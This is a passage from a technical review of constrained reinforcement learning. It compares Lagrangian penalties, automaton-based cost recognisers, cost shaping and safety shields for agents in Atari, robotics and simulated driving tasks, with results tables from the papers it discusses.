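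In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues penalise only the runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. In their example, two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. An ordinary penalty subtracts λ per unit of cost from every route's reward, so the third route is best only when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. If the penalty applies only to the two routes over the limit, the third is best when 3 exceeds 8 − 5λ, so any λ above 1 is enough. The agent's state must then include the cost so far, because the penalty depends on it.

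### A limit for each constraint

Instead of choosing prices, the designer can choose a limit dᵢ for each constraint and let training find the price λᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two operations:

- The agent improves its policy at the current prices, using the reward r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₖcₖ.
- The algorithm measures each constraint's average total cost, J_cᵢ, and changes λᵢ to λᵢ + η(J_cᵢ − dᵢ), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size η is a small positive number.

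Suppose each joint of a robot arm is allowed two dithering violations per run and η is 0.1. If the elbow averages five violations, its penalty weight rises by 0.3, and if the shoulder averages one, its weight falls by 0.1.

These multipliers often overshoot. A multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the agent is already improving, and the agent is then overcautious until the multiplier comes down. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the abrupt changes to the optimisation problem that determines the multiplier. For a policy with average cost c and limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − c). This expression is linear in λ, so the exact solution is zero if c is below the limit and the highest permitted value if c is above it.

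Yu and colleagues add a curved term so the best penalty weight changes smoothly. Their method, which handles one constraint, also considers the cost of the most rewarding runs, so the penalty weight can rise before the average cost exceeds the limit. They tested it on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act on first-person images. In 6 of 18 settings, the agent met the cost limit and earned a higher average reward than the human baseline.

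A designer can also give every state its own penalty multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set these multipliers. The usual updates make such a network oscillate severely, so the method trains it towards calculated target values.

### What a summed cost hides

A summed cost needs only one limit and one multiplier, but it does not show which constraint the agent is breaking. Suppose a robot's six joints are allowed a total of 12 dithering violations per run. The total is 12 whether each joint has two violations or the front knee has all of them. If training shifts violations from the hip to the knee, neither the total nor the multiplier changes.

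Safety Gymnasium adds the costs of different violations into one cost per step. In one of its tasks, a car must reach a goal without entering hazards, touching vases or setting vases in motion. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) gave each kind of violation its own limit and multiplier. They could also change the limits after training, because the agent receives the limits as input.

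With all three limits at zero, the average return was −0.33. Relaxing only the hazard limit to 25 raised it to 2.36, while relaxing only the limit on moving vases raised it to 6.58. The moving-vase rule therefore reduced the agent's return more than the hazard rule did, a difference that a summed cost could not have shown. With a limit of 15 on each part, the agent earned 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while the version with a single summed cost earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. Separate limits did better on both measures, but this comparison uses only one chosen combination of limits.

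Separate limits on the parts do not automatically limit the total cost. In another setting of the same experiment, the three parts had costs of 13.72, 2.19 and 14.25. Each was well below 25, but the benchmark's total was 27.85. If the total matters too, it needs its own limit.

When every agent in a team receives the same summed cost, that cost also doesn't show which agent caused it, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out. Its method divides the cost among the agents according to what happened in the run, but still applies the limit to the exact total.

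Some methods use the maximum instead of a sum. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) converts each violation into a probability that the robot loses all its future reward, and uses only the largest probability. Several small violations then cannot add up to a large penalty. However, reducing any violation except the largest does not change the penalty at that step.

Even with separate multipliers, a wide margin on one constraint can offset a violation of another during training. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) shows that this can happen in the Lagrangian sum until the violated constraint's multiplier has grown large enough. Recogniser costs limit this effect because they are never negative. The margin on a constraint therefore can't exceed its limit, and a constraint with a limit of zero has no margin to offset other violations.

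### How much an expected-cost limit permits

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also measured how often agents exceed a limit that they meet on average. In a simpler version of the car task, three variants of their agent had a limit of 25 on average cost. All three met it, with averages between 19.2 and 24.4. But 29 to 36% of runs had a cost above 25, and the average cost of those runs was between 46 and 54.

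Two other variants limited the expected amount by which a run's cost exceeds 25. Only 9.4% and 0.7% of their runs went over 25. Their returns were 33.3 and 30.1, compared with 34.0 to 36.8 for the variants that limited average cost. The stricter limit made high-cost runs much rarer and reduced reward modestly.

For rules that the agent should never break, the limit on expected cost is usually small. If each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations.

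These bounds add up across constraints, so five constraints with this limit guarantee only that at most 5% of runs violate any constraint. The figure is exactly 5% if each constraint is violated in 1% of runs and no run violates more than one. To guarantee that at most 1% of runs violate the whole specification, the designer can set each limit to 0.002.

### Automata for the goal as well as the constraints

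In the methods above, an ordinary reward describes the goal. Wagner and colleagues describe both the goal and the constraint with automata that accept or reject infinite runs, so either can be a liveness property. The agent maximises the probability of reaching its goal while satisfying the constraint with at least a chosen probability. The method joins both automata to the task's MDP, as with the recognisers.

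The best policy may pick one of two memoryless policies at random at the start of a run and follow it throughout. A 90% safety requirement can therefore produce an agent that, in some runs, follows the riskier policy from the first step. If the constraint must hold with certainty, this random choice is unnecessary. Wagner and colleagues' learning algorithm approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but they note that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal result after a fixed number of samples.

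They also found that translating the two automata into reward machines separately can fail, because a run can satisfy an automaton and still receive no reward from the corresponding machine, and the constraint may force the agent into such runs. Their solution gives the two machines a shared memory and makes the agent commit to the set of states in which it will remain. A safety recogniser with a permanent violation state does not have this problem. If it assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 afterwards, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a violation.

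When a policy must maximise a discounted reward and satisfy a rule with certainty, there may be no best policy. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each step of work and must eventually visit a charging station. Delaying the visit by one more step always earns slightly more, but delaying it forever breaks the rule. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, prove that a policy within any chosen distance of the upper limit on reward can still be found in polynomial time.

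A penalty can express a strict safety rule exactly, even though no penalty could express the 10% risk in the example with two routes. Zeitler and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about agents that must stay within a given set of states. If this is possible, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal, and a suitably modified reward leads to it. The theorem covers the rule "never enter a violation state" in a finite augmented MDP.

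### A cost that rises before the violation

A cost that appears only at the violation gives the agent little guidance on the steps leading up to it. Quint and colleagues also observe that the penalty often has to be large, which can make the agent too cautious early in training and slow its exploration. Their remedy is a dense cost, which charges the agent for approaching a violation and refunds the charge if it backs away:

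G′(q, q′) = G(q′) + β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)).

Here q and q′ are the recogniser's states before and after the step, G is the original cost, and β sets the size of the addition. The potential Φ measures how close a violation is:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps from q to a violation / baseline).

The potential is close to 0 when a violation is far off and reaches 1 at the violation. Quint and colleagues set the baseline to the length of a run divided by the cost limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses runs of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, which would give a baseline of 40.

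Suppose the recogniser moves from a state where a violation is 80 steps away on average to one where it is 10 steps away. The potential rises from (1/2)² = 0.25 to (1/2)^0.25 = 0.84. With γ = 0.99, the charge is β(0.99 × 0.84 − 0.25), or about 0.58β. Moving straight back gives a refund of about 0.59β. Halving the baseline to 20 would raise the charge only slightly, to about 0.64β. Quint and colleagues also found that the exact baseline mattered little.

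The expected number of steps to a violation depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the automaton. After left, right, left, the dithering recogniser is always one move from a violation. But if the agent almost never moves right at that point, the expected number of steps is large and the potential is low. The dense cost therefore shrinks as the agent learns to avoid the violation, and grows if the agent starts to commit it again.

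### Whether the best policy stays the same

Quint and colleagues chose this form of cost so that the added terms would not change which policy is best. They rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The reason is that the terms cancel. Over a run of T steps from q₀ to q_T, their discounted sum is

β(γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀)).

All the potentials between the first and the last cancel. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −βΦ(q₀), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This argument assumes a fixed potential, and constrained training adds further complications.

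Quint and colleagues re-estimate the potential between runs as the policy changes, but keep it fixed within each run, so the terms still cancel there. However, the learning algorithm may combine steps from many runs. The Atari agents, for instance, use DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. If stored steps keep the costs calculated when they occurred, the cost added for approaching a violation and the amount later subtracted may come from different potentials. They then no longer cancel, and the agent has to learn from costs that keep changing.

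When a run ends, its discounted cost includes a remainder that depends on the potential of the final state. Suppose that two policies commit no violations in 50 steps, but one finishes in a state with potential 0.84 and the other in a state with potential 0.25. Their discounted costs differ by 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.59β, or about 0.36β, which could reverse their order if their rewards are similar. For runs of 1,000 steps, the difference is negligible. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run removes the remainder.

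Shaping also loosens a cost limit, because the shaped total is lower than the original by βΦ(q₀). If β is 1 and the starting potential is 0.25, a limit of 25 on the shaped cost allows a real cost of up to 25.25, which hardly matters. But a limit of 0.01 allows up to 0.26, which is 26 times the intended limit.

The shift can also depend on the policy if the algorithm adds up costs without discounting, as safety benchmarks usually do. The dense cost then falls by 0.01βΦ at every step that an agent stays in the same recogniser state. Over 1,000 steps, the total reduction is about 8.4β at a potential of 0.84, but only 2.5β at 0.25. An agent that stays near a violation would therefore appear to have more room under the limit than one that stays further away. The simplest solution is to use the dense cost to improve the policy, and the original cost to update the multiplier and report results.

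### Quint and colleagues' results

The Safety Gym experiments tested whether giving the agent the recogniser's state helps. Both versions of the agent used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 25. A single constraint covered all the hazards, so these experiments don't show how well several recognisers work together.

With the recogniser's state, the cost accumulated over training fell in 11 of 12 environments. In one task where a simple robot pushes a box, it fell from 54% to 6% of the cost of an agent trained without constraints. The exception was the harder of the simple robot's two button tasks, where the cost rose from 12% to 14%.

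Results at the end of training were more mixed. Violations over the last 25 runs fell in nine environments and rose in three, while returns rose in seven and fell in five. Some agents of both kinds were safe mainly because they did very little. In the car's harder goal task, for example, the two kinds had returns of 0.5% and 2.1% of the unconstrained agent's.

Quint and colleagues report that their version "strictly dominates" the other in 6 of 12 environments, meaning that it is at least as good on both return and cost and better on one of them. That count is correct if cost means the total over training, but it falls to 4 if cost means violations at the end of training. The total measures the harm done while learning, whereas final violations indicate how safe the trained agent is. The results table also omits the spread between training runs.

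The recogniser's state probably helped because it presents the relevant fact in a form that is easier to learn from. It adds little or no new information in this case, since the translation function reads distance sensors that the agent already receives.

For Atari, Quint and colleagues used fixed penalties between 0 and 0.01 per violation and trained a separate agent for each constraint. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played for 100,000 more, with at least 15 combinations of seeds per setting. The table compares agents trained without a constraint with agents trained under the setting that produced the fewest violations.

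| Game and constraint | Violations per 100 steps, without and with | Reward per game, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repeated moves | 13.59, 0.45 | 272, 297 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.12, 0.0008 | 272, 264 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball | 13.40, 6.15 | 272, 315 |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 9.74, 2.71 | 2,250, 1,859 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61, 0.08 | 2,250, 1,609 |
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 10.88, 5.39 | 605, 599 |
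| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53, 0.00 | 605, 595 |

Penalties reduced violations, often by a factor of ten or more, and usually had little effect on the reward. But the comparison does not show how much the recogniser's state or the dense cost contributed, because the unconstrained agents also lacked the penalty. The dense cost was part of the best setting in only two of these seven cases. Larger penalties did not always work better. The smallest nonzero penalty was best for repeated moves and dithering in Breakout, while the largest was best in Seaquest and for both Space Invaders rules in the table.

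Of these experiments, the half-cheetah, with its six dithering recognisers, comes closest to a specification with several constraints. The penalty was the same size for every joint, and the results give a single violation count for the whole robot.

| Penalty size | Reward per run | Dithering violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint or recogniser state | 1,555 | 82.8 |
| 0 | 1,459 | 80.6 |
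| 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 |

With a penalty of zero, the agent received the recognisers' states but had no reason to use them, and it dithered almost as much as before. A penalty of 10 reduced violations by a quarter and raised the reward by 62%, although the rewards at that setting varied by more than 400. A penalty of 1,000 reduced violations by 80% but cut the reward by 59%. None of the penalties eliminated dithering, and the single violation count does not show whether the remaining violations were spread over all six joints or concentrated in one.

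### Training under several constraints

Research on larger sets of constraints mostly uses costs based on the current state, such as speed or contact, instead of automata. The clearest comparison is in *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026), which trained simulated robots on recorded data with either two or three constraints. The first constraint penalised collisions or leaving the permitted area, the second penalised driving too fast, and the third penalised driving too slowly.

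The table gives the worst cost as a multiple of its limit, so any figure above 1 means at least one constraint failed. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and PDCA are existing methods that use Lagrange multipliers.

| Method | Ball robot, two constraints | Ball robot, three | Car, two constraints | Car, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1.25 | 1.71 | 0.99 | 2.88 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| PDCA | 0.98 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.79 |
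| CORMA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

All three multiplier methods did much worse with the third constraint. Part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because if the agent's behaviour stays the same, adding a constraint can raise the maximum across constraints but cannot lower it. The third constraint also conflicts with the speed limit, so the results do not separate the effect of more constraints from that of conflicting ones.

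CORMA trains a separate network for each constraint to predict how much reward is achievable within that constraint's limit. It then combines the predictions, weighting the constraints differently depending on the situation. Replacing these networks with a single one for all the constraints pushed the worst cost above its limit in all eight tasks with three constraints, to between 1.27 and 1.87, compared with 0.89 to 0.97 for CORMA. This is good evidence for handling constraints separately during learning, at least for three constraints and recorded data.

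*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why adding the penalties together can cause problems. Each constraint pushes the policy in some direction at every update. If two constraints push in nearly the same direction, their effects add up and the agent becomes too cautious. If they push in opposite directions, learning can stall. Two recognisers that detect almost the same behaviour could therefore make the agent too cautious, even though neither contains a mistake.

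Yao and colleagues' method compares the directions in which the constraints would move the policy, and sets aside any constraint whose direction nearly duplicates or opposes that of one already selected. It then updates the policy using one of the remaining constraints, chosen at random. The order of comparison changes each time, so no constraint is permanently excluded. Yao and colleagues report better safety and reward, but any single update may ignore a constraint that the agent is breaking.

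Separate limits also make partial failures easier to diagnose. *MC-CPO* (2026) applies them to a simulated tutoring system that teaches 25 concepts. The agent met every limit in eight of ten training runs. In the other two, it exceeded only the limit on cognitive demand, by a small amount. Agents trained with a penalty added to the reward met none of the limits in any run.

Language models show a similar decline as instructions accumulate, although the constraints in *MDP-GRPO* (2026) govern features such as format, punctuation and length rather than safety. When prompts contained four constraints, the model satisfied all of them less than 10% of the time before training. With five, the best method satisfied them all about 20% of the time, compared with 12% for standard training. If the constraints were independent and equally difficult, a model that satisfied each one about 72% of the time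 would satisfy all five only about 20% of the time.

In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints. But this bound assumes a fixed set of states, and each added recogniser also multiplies the number of states in the augmented MDP.

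In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated quadrotor had to stay below a ceiling and between two side boundaries. It satisfied all three constraints in every sampled run, with every training seed. To achieve this, the method relies on a hovering controller and a precomputed region strictly inside all three boundaries, rather than on penalties.

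## Blocking actions that lead to a violation

A penalty discourages violations, but the agent can still commit them. Blocking instead checks each action against the recogniser before the agent carries it out, and substitutes another action if the chosen one would break the rule.

### A one-step check

Quint and colleagues added such a check to their Atari agents. DQN, the algorithm that trained these agents, estimates the value of every available action, which ranks them. The check converts the top-ranked action into a token and looks up the state the recogniser would enter. If that is the violation state, the check moves down the ranking until it finds an allowed action. The token must therefore be known before the action takes effect. This is true of a token such as "left", which depends only on the chosen action, but not of a token for the distance to a hazard, which depends on where the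 robot ends up.

The table compares agents that used the check with agents trained without a constraint. The last column gives results for agents that had the check active in training but switched off afterwards.

| Game and constraint | Reward per game: no constraint | Reward per game: check always on | Violations per 100 steps: no constraint | Violations per 100 steps: check in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
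| Breakout, repeated moves | 272 | 302 | 13.59 | 0.09 |
| Breakout, dithering | 272 | 295 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball | 272 | 218 | 13.40 | 0.11 |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 2,250 | 1,927 | 9.74 | 8.30 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250 | 2,285 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 605 | 587 | 10.88 | 14.62 |
| Space Invaders, nearest bullet | 605 | 614 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 605 | 627 | 0.53 | 0.008 |

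There were no violations whenever the check was active during evaluation. The reward rose in five cases and fell in three, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Quint and colleagues also report only the settings that gave the highest reward. The clearest loss was in Breakout, where the paddle-and-ball rule cut the reward by a fifth. With the check active only in training, the reward under that rule was 282.

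Training with the check did not always teach the agent to follow the rule. In Space Invaders, agents trained with the check and then run without it repeated moves more often than agents that had never had it. An agent may keep choosing a forbidden action if the check always replaces it with another, so the check has to stay on in deployment.

The check worked because an allowed action always existed. For example, after left, right, left, a move to the right completes the dithering pattern, but a pause or another move to the left does not. Quint and colleagues acknowledge that all their constraints had this property, and that others might require the agent to look further ahead. They also tested the check only with DQN. A robot with continuous actions has no ranked list of actions, so it would need another way to choose a replacement.

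Even when an allowed action exists, the agent may not finish its task. Suppose the corridor robot has to obey only the carpet rule and ranks its moves right, stay, left on every cell. On the plain cell, the check blocks its first attempt to move right, so it stays for one step and reaches the goal in five steps. If its ranking is right, left, stay, it moves back and forth between the wet cell and the plain cell forever without breaking the rule. An agent that sees the recogniser's state can learn to wait instead.

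### When one step is too late

A vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed 4, with 10 free cells ahead. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. The rule is that it must not hit the wall.

If the vehicle accelerates to speed 5, it moves five cells and has five free cells left before the wall. The one-step check allows this because the vehicle does not hit anything. The vehicle then brakes to speed 4 and has one free cell left. Two steps after the mistake, it can choose only speeds 3, 4 and 5, and the check blocks all three because each would take it into the wall.

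Braking from speed v to a stop takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells. That is 6 cells from speed 4 and 10 from speed 5, so the vehicle could not stop in time once it had accelerated. The recogniser applied its rule correctly, but the rule does not account for momentum. To block the acceleration, the agent also needs a model of how the vehicle moves.

### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, combine the safety rules with such a model before training begins. They construct a shield in four steps:

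- A safety automaton represents the rules, as the recognisers do.
- A second automaton, the abstraction, describes everything the environment might do. It needs no probabilities and can leave out details that don't affect safety.
- The product of the two automata becomes a game. At each step the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never enters a violation state.
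- An algorithm deletes the violation states, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a deleted state at the next step. It repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever.

The shield allows an action only if it keeps the agent in the winning region. For the vehicle, once the violation states are deleted, the next round of deletions removes the state with speed 4 and one free cell, and the round after that removes the state with speed 5 and five free cells. Accelerating at speed 4 with 10 free cells would lead to this second state, so the shield blocks it but still lets the vehicle keep its speed for one more step.

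Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the shield computed from it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at the maximum inflow could add 6 litres, which would take a tank at 94 litres to 100.

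Neither the water-level rules nor the valve rules would, on their own, forbid opening the valve at 94 litres. The level rules would allow it because the controller could close the valve a second later, and the valve rules don't depend on the level. The shield detects the danger because it solves one game for all the rules together.

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice with a safe action afterwards. In the second case, the agent can learn either by receiving a punishment for its original choice or by crediting that choice with the reward that followed. This kind of shield can also protect an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

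Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first, correctness, means that every run satisfies the rules and that the shield always allows at least one action. For this to hold, the run must start in the winning region, and the abstraction must include everything the real environment can do. If the tank had a leak that the abstraction left out, the guarantee would not hold.

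The other property, minimal interference, means that the shield blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with both the abstraction and the history so far, in which the action can lead to a violation whatever the agent does next. The real environment may differ from that one, so a shield with this property can still block harmless actions if the abstraction is crude.

### Allowing a small risk

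A classical shield blocks any action that could eventually lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a vehicle's brakes can fail once in a million uses, the shield might prevent it from driving at all. Probabilistic shields instead allow a limited risk, such as a 1% chance of a violation during a run.

An early version, the δ-shield, compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action available and blocks those that are much worse. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show why this does not enforce a limit on risk over the whole run. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut at each of two points, with a 10% chance of an accident each time, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Under a 20% limit, it may take one shortcut (19% total risk) but not both (27.1%). A δ-shield assesses each shortcut separately, so it allows both or neither.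 The recogniser's state doesn't help, because it is the same whether the agent took the first shortcut without an accident or didn't take it.

Even a shield with memory can't always enforce a limit on the probability of a violation without interfering with acceptable policies. Suppose that the limit is at most 50%, and that chance sends an agent down one of two branches with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action and one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that chooses the bad action on only one branch is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it on both always causes a violation. When the agent chooses the bad action on one branch, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the other. Allowing the bad action on both branches therefore lets an unsafe policy through, while blocking it on either branch interferes with an acceptable one. Heck and colleagues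 prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the agent commit in advance. Their method, ProbShield, first calculates an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of a violation from every state. It then adds a number to the state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. A run begins with this number at the overall limit. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every state that could come next, under two conditions:

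- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level.
- No new level is below the calculated bound for its state.

In the two-branch example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It can assign a level of 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, which permits the bad action on the left only. It can also assign 0.5 to both and then choose the bad action with probability 0.5 on either, but it cannot assign 1 to both.

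Any memoryless policy on these extended states respects the limit both during and after training. If the calculated bounds are accurate enough, the best such policy also comes as close as desired to the best of all acceptable policies. The method requires a finite MDP with known probabilities for everything that affects safety, but the rewards can be unknown. It handles rules about history by using the augmented MDP.

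Heck and colleagues build their shields from records of what the agent tried to do. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add the agent's recorded choices one at a time, keeping each one only if the worst policy the shield would allow still respects the limit. The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety, with the limit set at 20%.

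| Shield | Choices allowed | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% |
| Classical | 21% | 0% |
| δ-shield | 100% | 24% |
| Built from records | 66% | 20% |
| Built during use | 54% | 16% |
| Built from records, without memory | 24% | 5% |

The shield built from records allowed three times as many choices as the classical one and used the whole 20%. Without memory, it lost most of this advantage. When the drone acted at random, it allowed no more choices than the classical shield, probably because random runs rarely repeat the same history. The version built during use changes only between runs, because Heck and colleagues prove that changing it after every step can let unsafe policies through.

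### A backup policy with a risk budget

*RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli's method for regular safety properties, uses a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy solely to avoid violations. Both policies take the recogniser's state as input. At step t, the task policy proposes an action, and the shield calculates the probability of ever violating the rule if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a threshold εₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

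The thresholds divide the overall limit ε. For runs of 100 steps and a limit of 5%, equal shares would give each step 0.05%. For runs without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest shares that shrink over time. The first step would get about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, and their total would never exceed 5%, however long the run.

Their Theorem 1 is not quite right. It states that the risk of the whole run is at most ε if the thresholds add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. Suppose ε is 10% and runs last ten steps, so each threshold is 1%. At the first step, every action has a 9% chance of causing a violation. After that, the agent can stay safe, but each step also offers a higher-reward shortcut with a 0.9% risk. The backup policy's risk at the start is 9%, so both conditions hold. The shield rejects the task policy's first action,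 but the backup policy's action has the same 9% risk. The shield then allows all nine shortcuts, so the total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.991⁹, or about 16%.

The proof assumes that no step risks more than its threshold. This is true when the task policy acts, but the backup policy may have to take a larger risk. The total risk is at most the sum of the thresholds plus the backup policy's risk at the start. The theorem therefore holds if that starting risk is zero. Otherwise, the designer can subtract it from ε and divide the rest among the thresholds.

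Equal shares are also very cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli describe a more flexible rule for practical use. The agent carries its remaining budget forward and deducts only the chance of an immediate violation. A step with no immediate danger uses none of the budget, so the thresholds can add up to far more than ε. The theorem doesn't cover this version, so its safety has to be judged from experiments.

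Goodall and Belardinelli compared *RECREG* with ProbShield in four small environments, giving both methods the exact transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | *RECREG*: safety, return | ProbShield: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
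| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

Each method fell slightly below the required safety once, *RECREG* in media streaming and ProbShield in colour bomb. In both cases the reported margin of error just reaches the requirement, so chance may explain the shortfall. *RECREG* received more reward in all four environments, although ProbShield is the method that can in theory reach the best acceptable policy. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower reward to its large set of actions, because the agent must choose a safety level for every possible next state. In media streaming, some of *RECREG*'s advantage may also come from taking more risk.

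When the probabilities are unknown, *RECREG* can estimate them by counting transitions. Its guarantee then holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of trials grows with the number of task states and with (H/ε′)², where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks and ε′ is the permitted error. For H = 30 and ε′ = 0.01, (H/ε′)² is nine million. Extra recognisers do not directly increase the number of trials, because their transitions are already known, but they may increase it indirectly by requiring a larger H.

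### Several rules in one automaton

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli put several rules into one automaton instead of using separate recognisers. The submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must never run out of oxygen and must never be hit. The automaton has only five states because the oxygen and collision rules need no memory, and each only adds transitions into the violation state.

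The 30-step deadline for surfacing, which was tested separately, needs an automaton with 31 states because it has to count the steps. Combining this automaton with the one for the other three rules could require a state for nearly every pair of their states.

Merging the recognisers' violation signals into one does little harm to a shield that only limits the probability of breaking at least one rule. Applying a stricter limit to collisions than to surfacing without a diver would require separate signals.

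In these experiments, *RECREG* used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of the game and trains on simulated play. The shield simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy many times and averaged the violations. The automaton labelled the violations, but the network had to track history itself. For both specifications, *RECREG* scored higher than two other safety methods and had a low violation rate. The combined rules were a weak test because they largely describe good play, and even an unconstrained agent rarely broke them. The method also had no formal guarantee here, and the threshold was fixed at 1% per step in games of up to 27,000 steps.

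### Unknown probabilities and separate limits

Several recent methods aim to protect the agent while it is still learning how its environment behaves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a set of transition probabilities that fit the data so far and allows only behaviour that is safe under all of them. The shield is strict at first and loosens as data accumulate, and its safety guarantee holds with high confidence throughout learning. In the paper's experiments, shields that relied on a single best estimate of the probabilities sometimes let the agent break the safety limit.

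*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together. It assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theory mainly covers deterministic environments.

The methods so far enforce one limit on the probability of a violation. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli allow a separate limit for each rule, such as 1% for collisions and 5% for dithering, and guarantee that the agent respects them all during and after training. They know of no earlier shield with a strict guarantee of this kind. The state contains one number per limit, much like ProbShield's safety level, and the agent must choose new values for all these numbers at every step.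 SC2 also restricts the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, rather than the actions themselves. Under a 10% limit, for example, an agent may take an action with a 20% risk half the time if the alternative carries no risk.

SC2 can also enforce a probability limit that contains another. In its experiments, the agent had to have at least a 0.9 probability of remaining in states from which its chance of staying safe forever was at least 0.6. A designer might use such a rule to limit how often a person has to take over from the agent, which an ordinary limit on violations can't express.

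The researchers trained agents under this rule, and under a looser version with 0.5 in place of 0.9, in four environments. The largest, a Pac-Man maze, had more than 100,000 states. They did not compare SC2 with other methods, and every experiment used a single nested rule about one set of unsafe states. The guarantee for several separate limits is therefore supported only by the proof, and the difficulty of using it in practice is unknown. With ten recognisers, the agent would have to choose ten numbers for every possible next state, and ProbShield was already hard to train with one.

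## Combining separately built filters on the agent's actions

A designer with several rules can build one shield for all of them, or build a separate shield for each rule and allow an action only if every shield allows it. Each separate calculation is much smaller because it solves a game with a single recogniser instead of the product of them all.

To be combined, separately built shields must supply lists of allowed actions instead of replacing the agent's choices one after another. Suppose shield A allows left and stay and replaces anything else with left, while shield B allows right and stay and replaces anything else with right. If the agent chooses right, A changes it to left and B changes it back to right, which A forbids, even though both shields allow stay. Heck and colleagues convert a replacing shield into a list of allowed actions by taking the choices it leaves unchanged.

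### When the shields have no action in common

Three shields can each leave the agent two options and together leave it none.

| | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield A | allows | allows | blocks |
| Shield B | allows | blocks | allows |
| Shield C | blocks | allows | allows |

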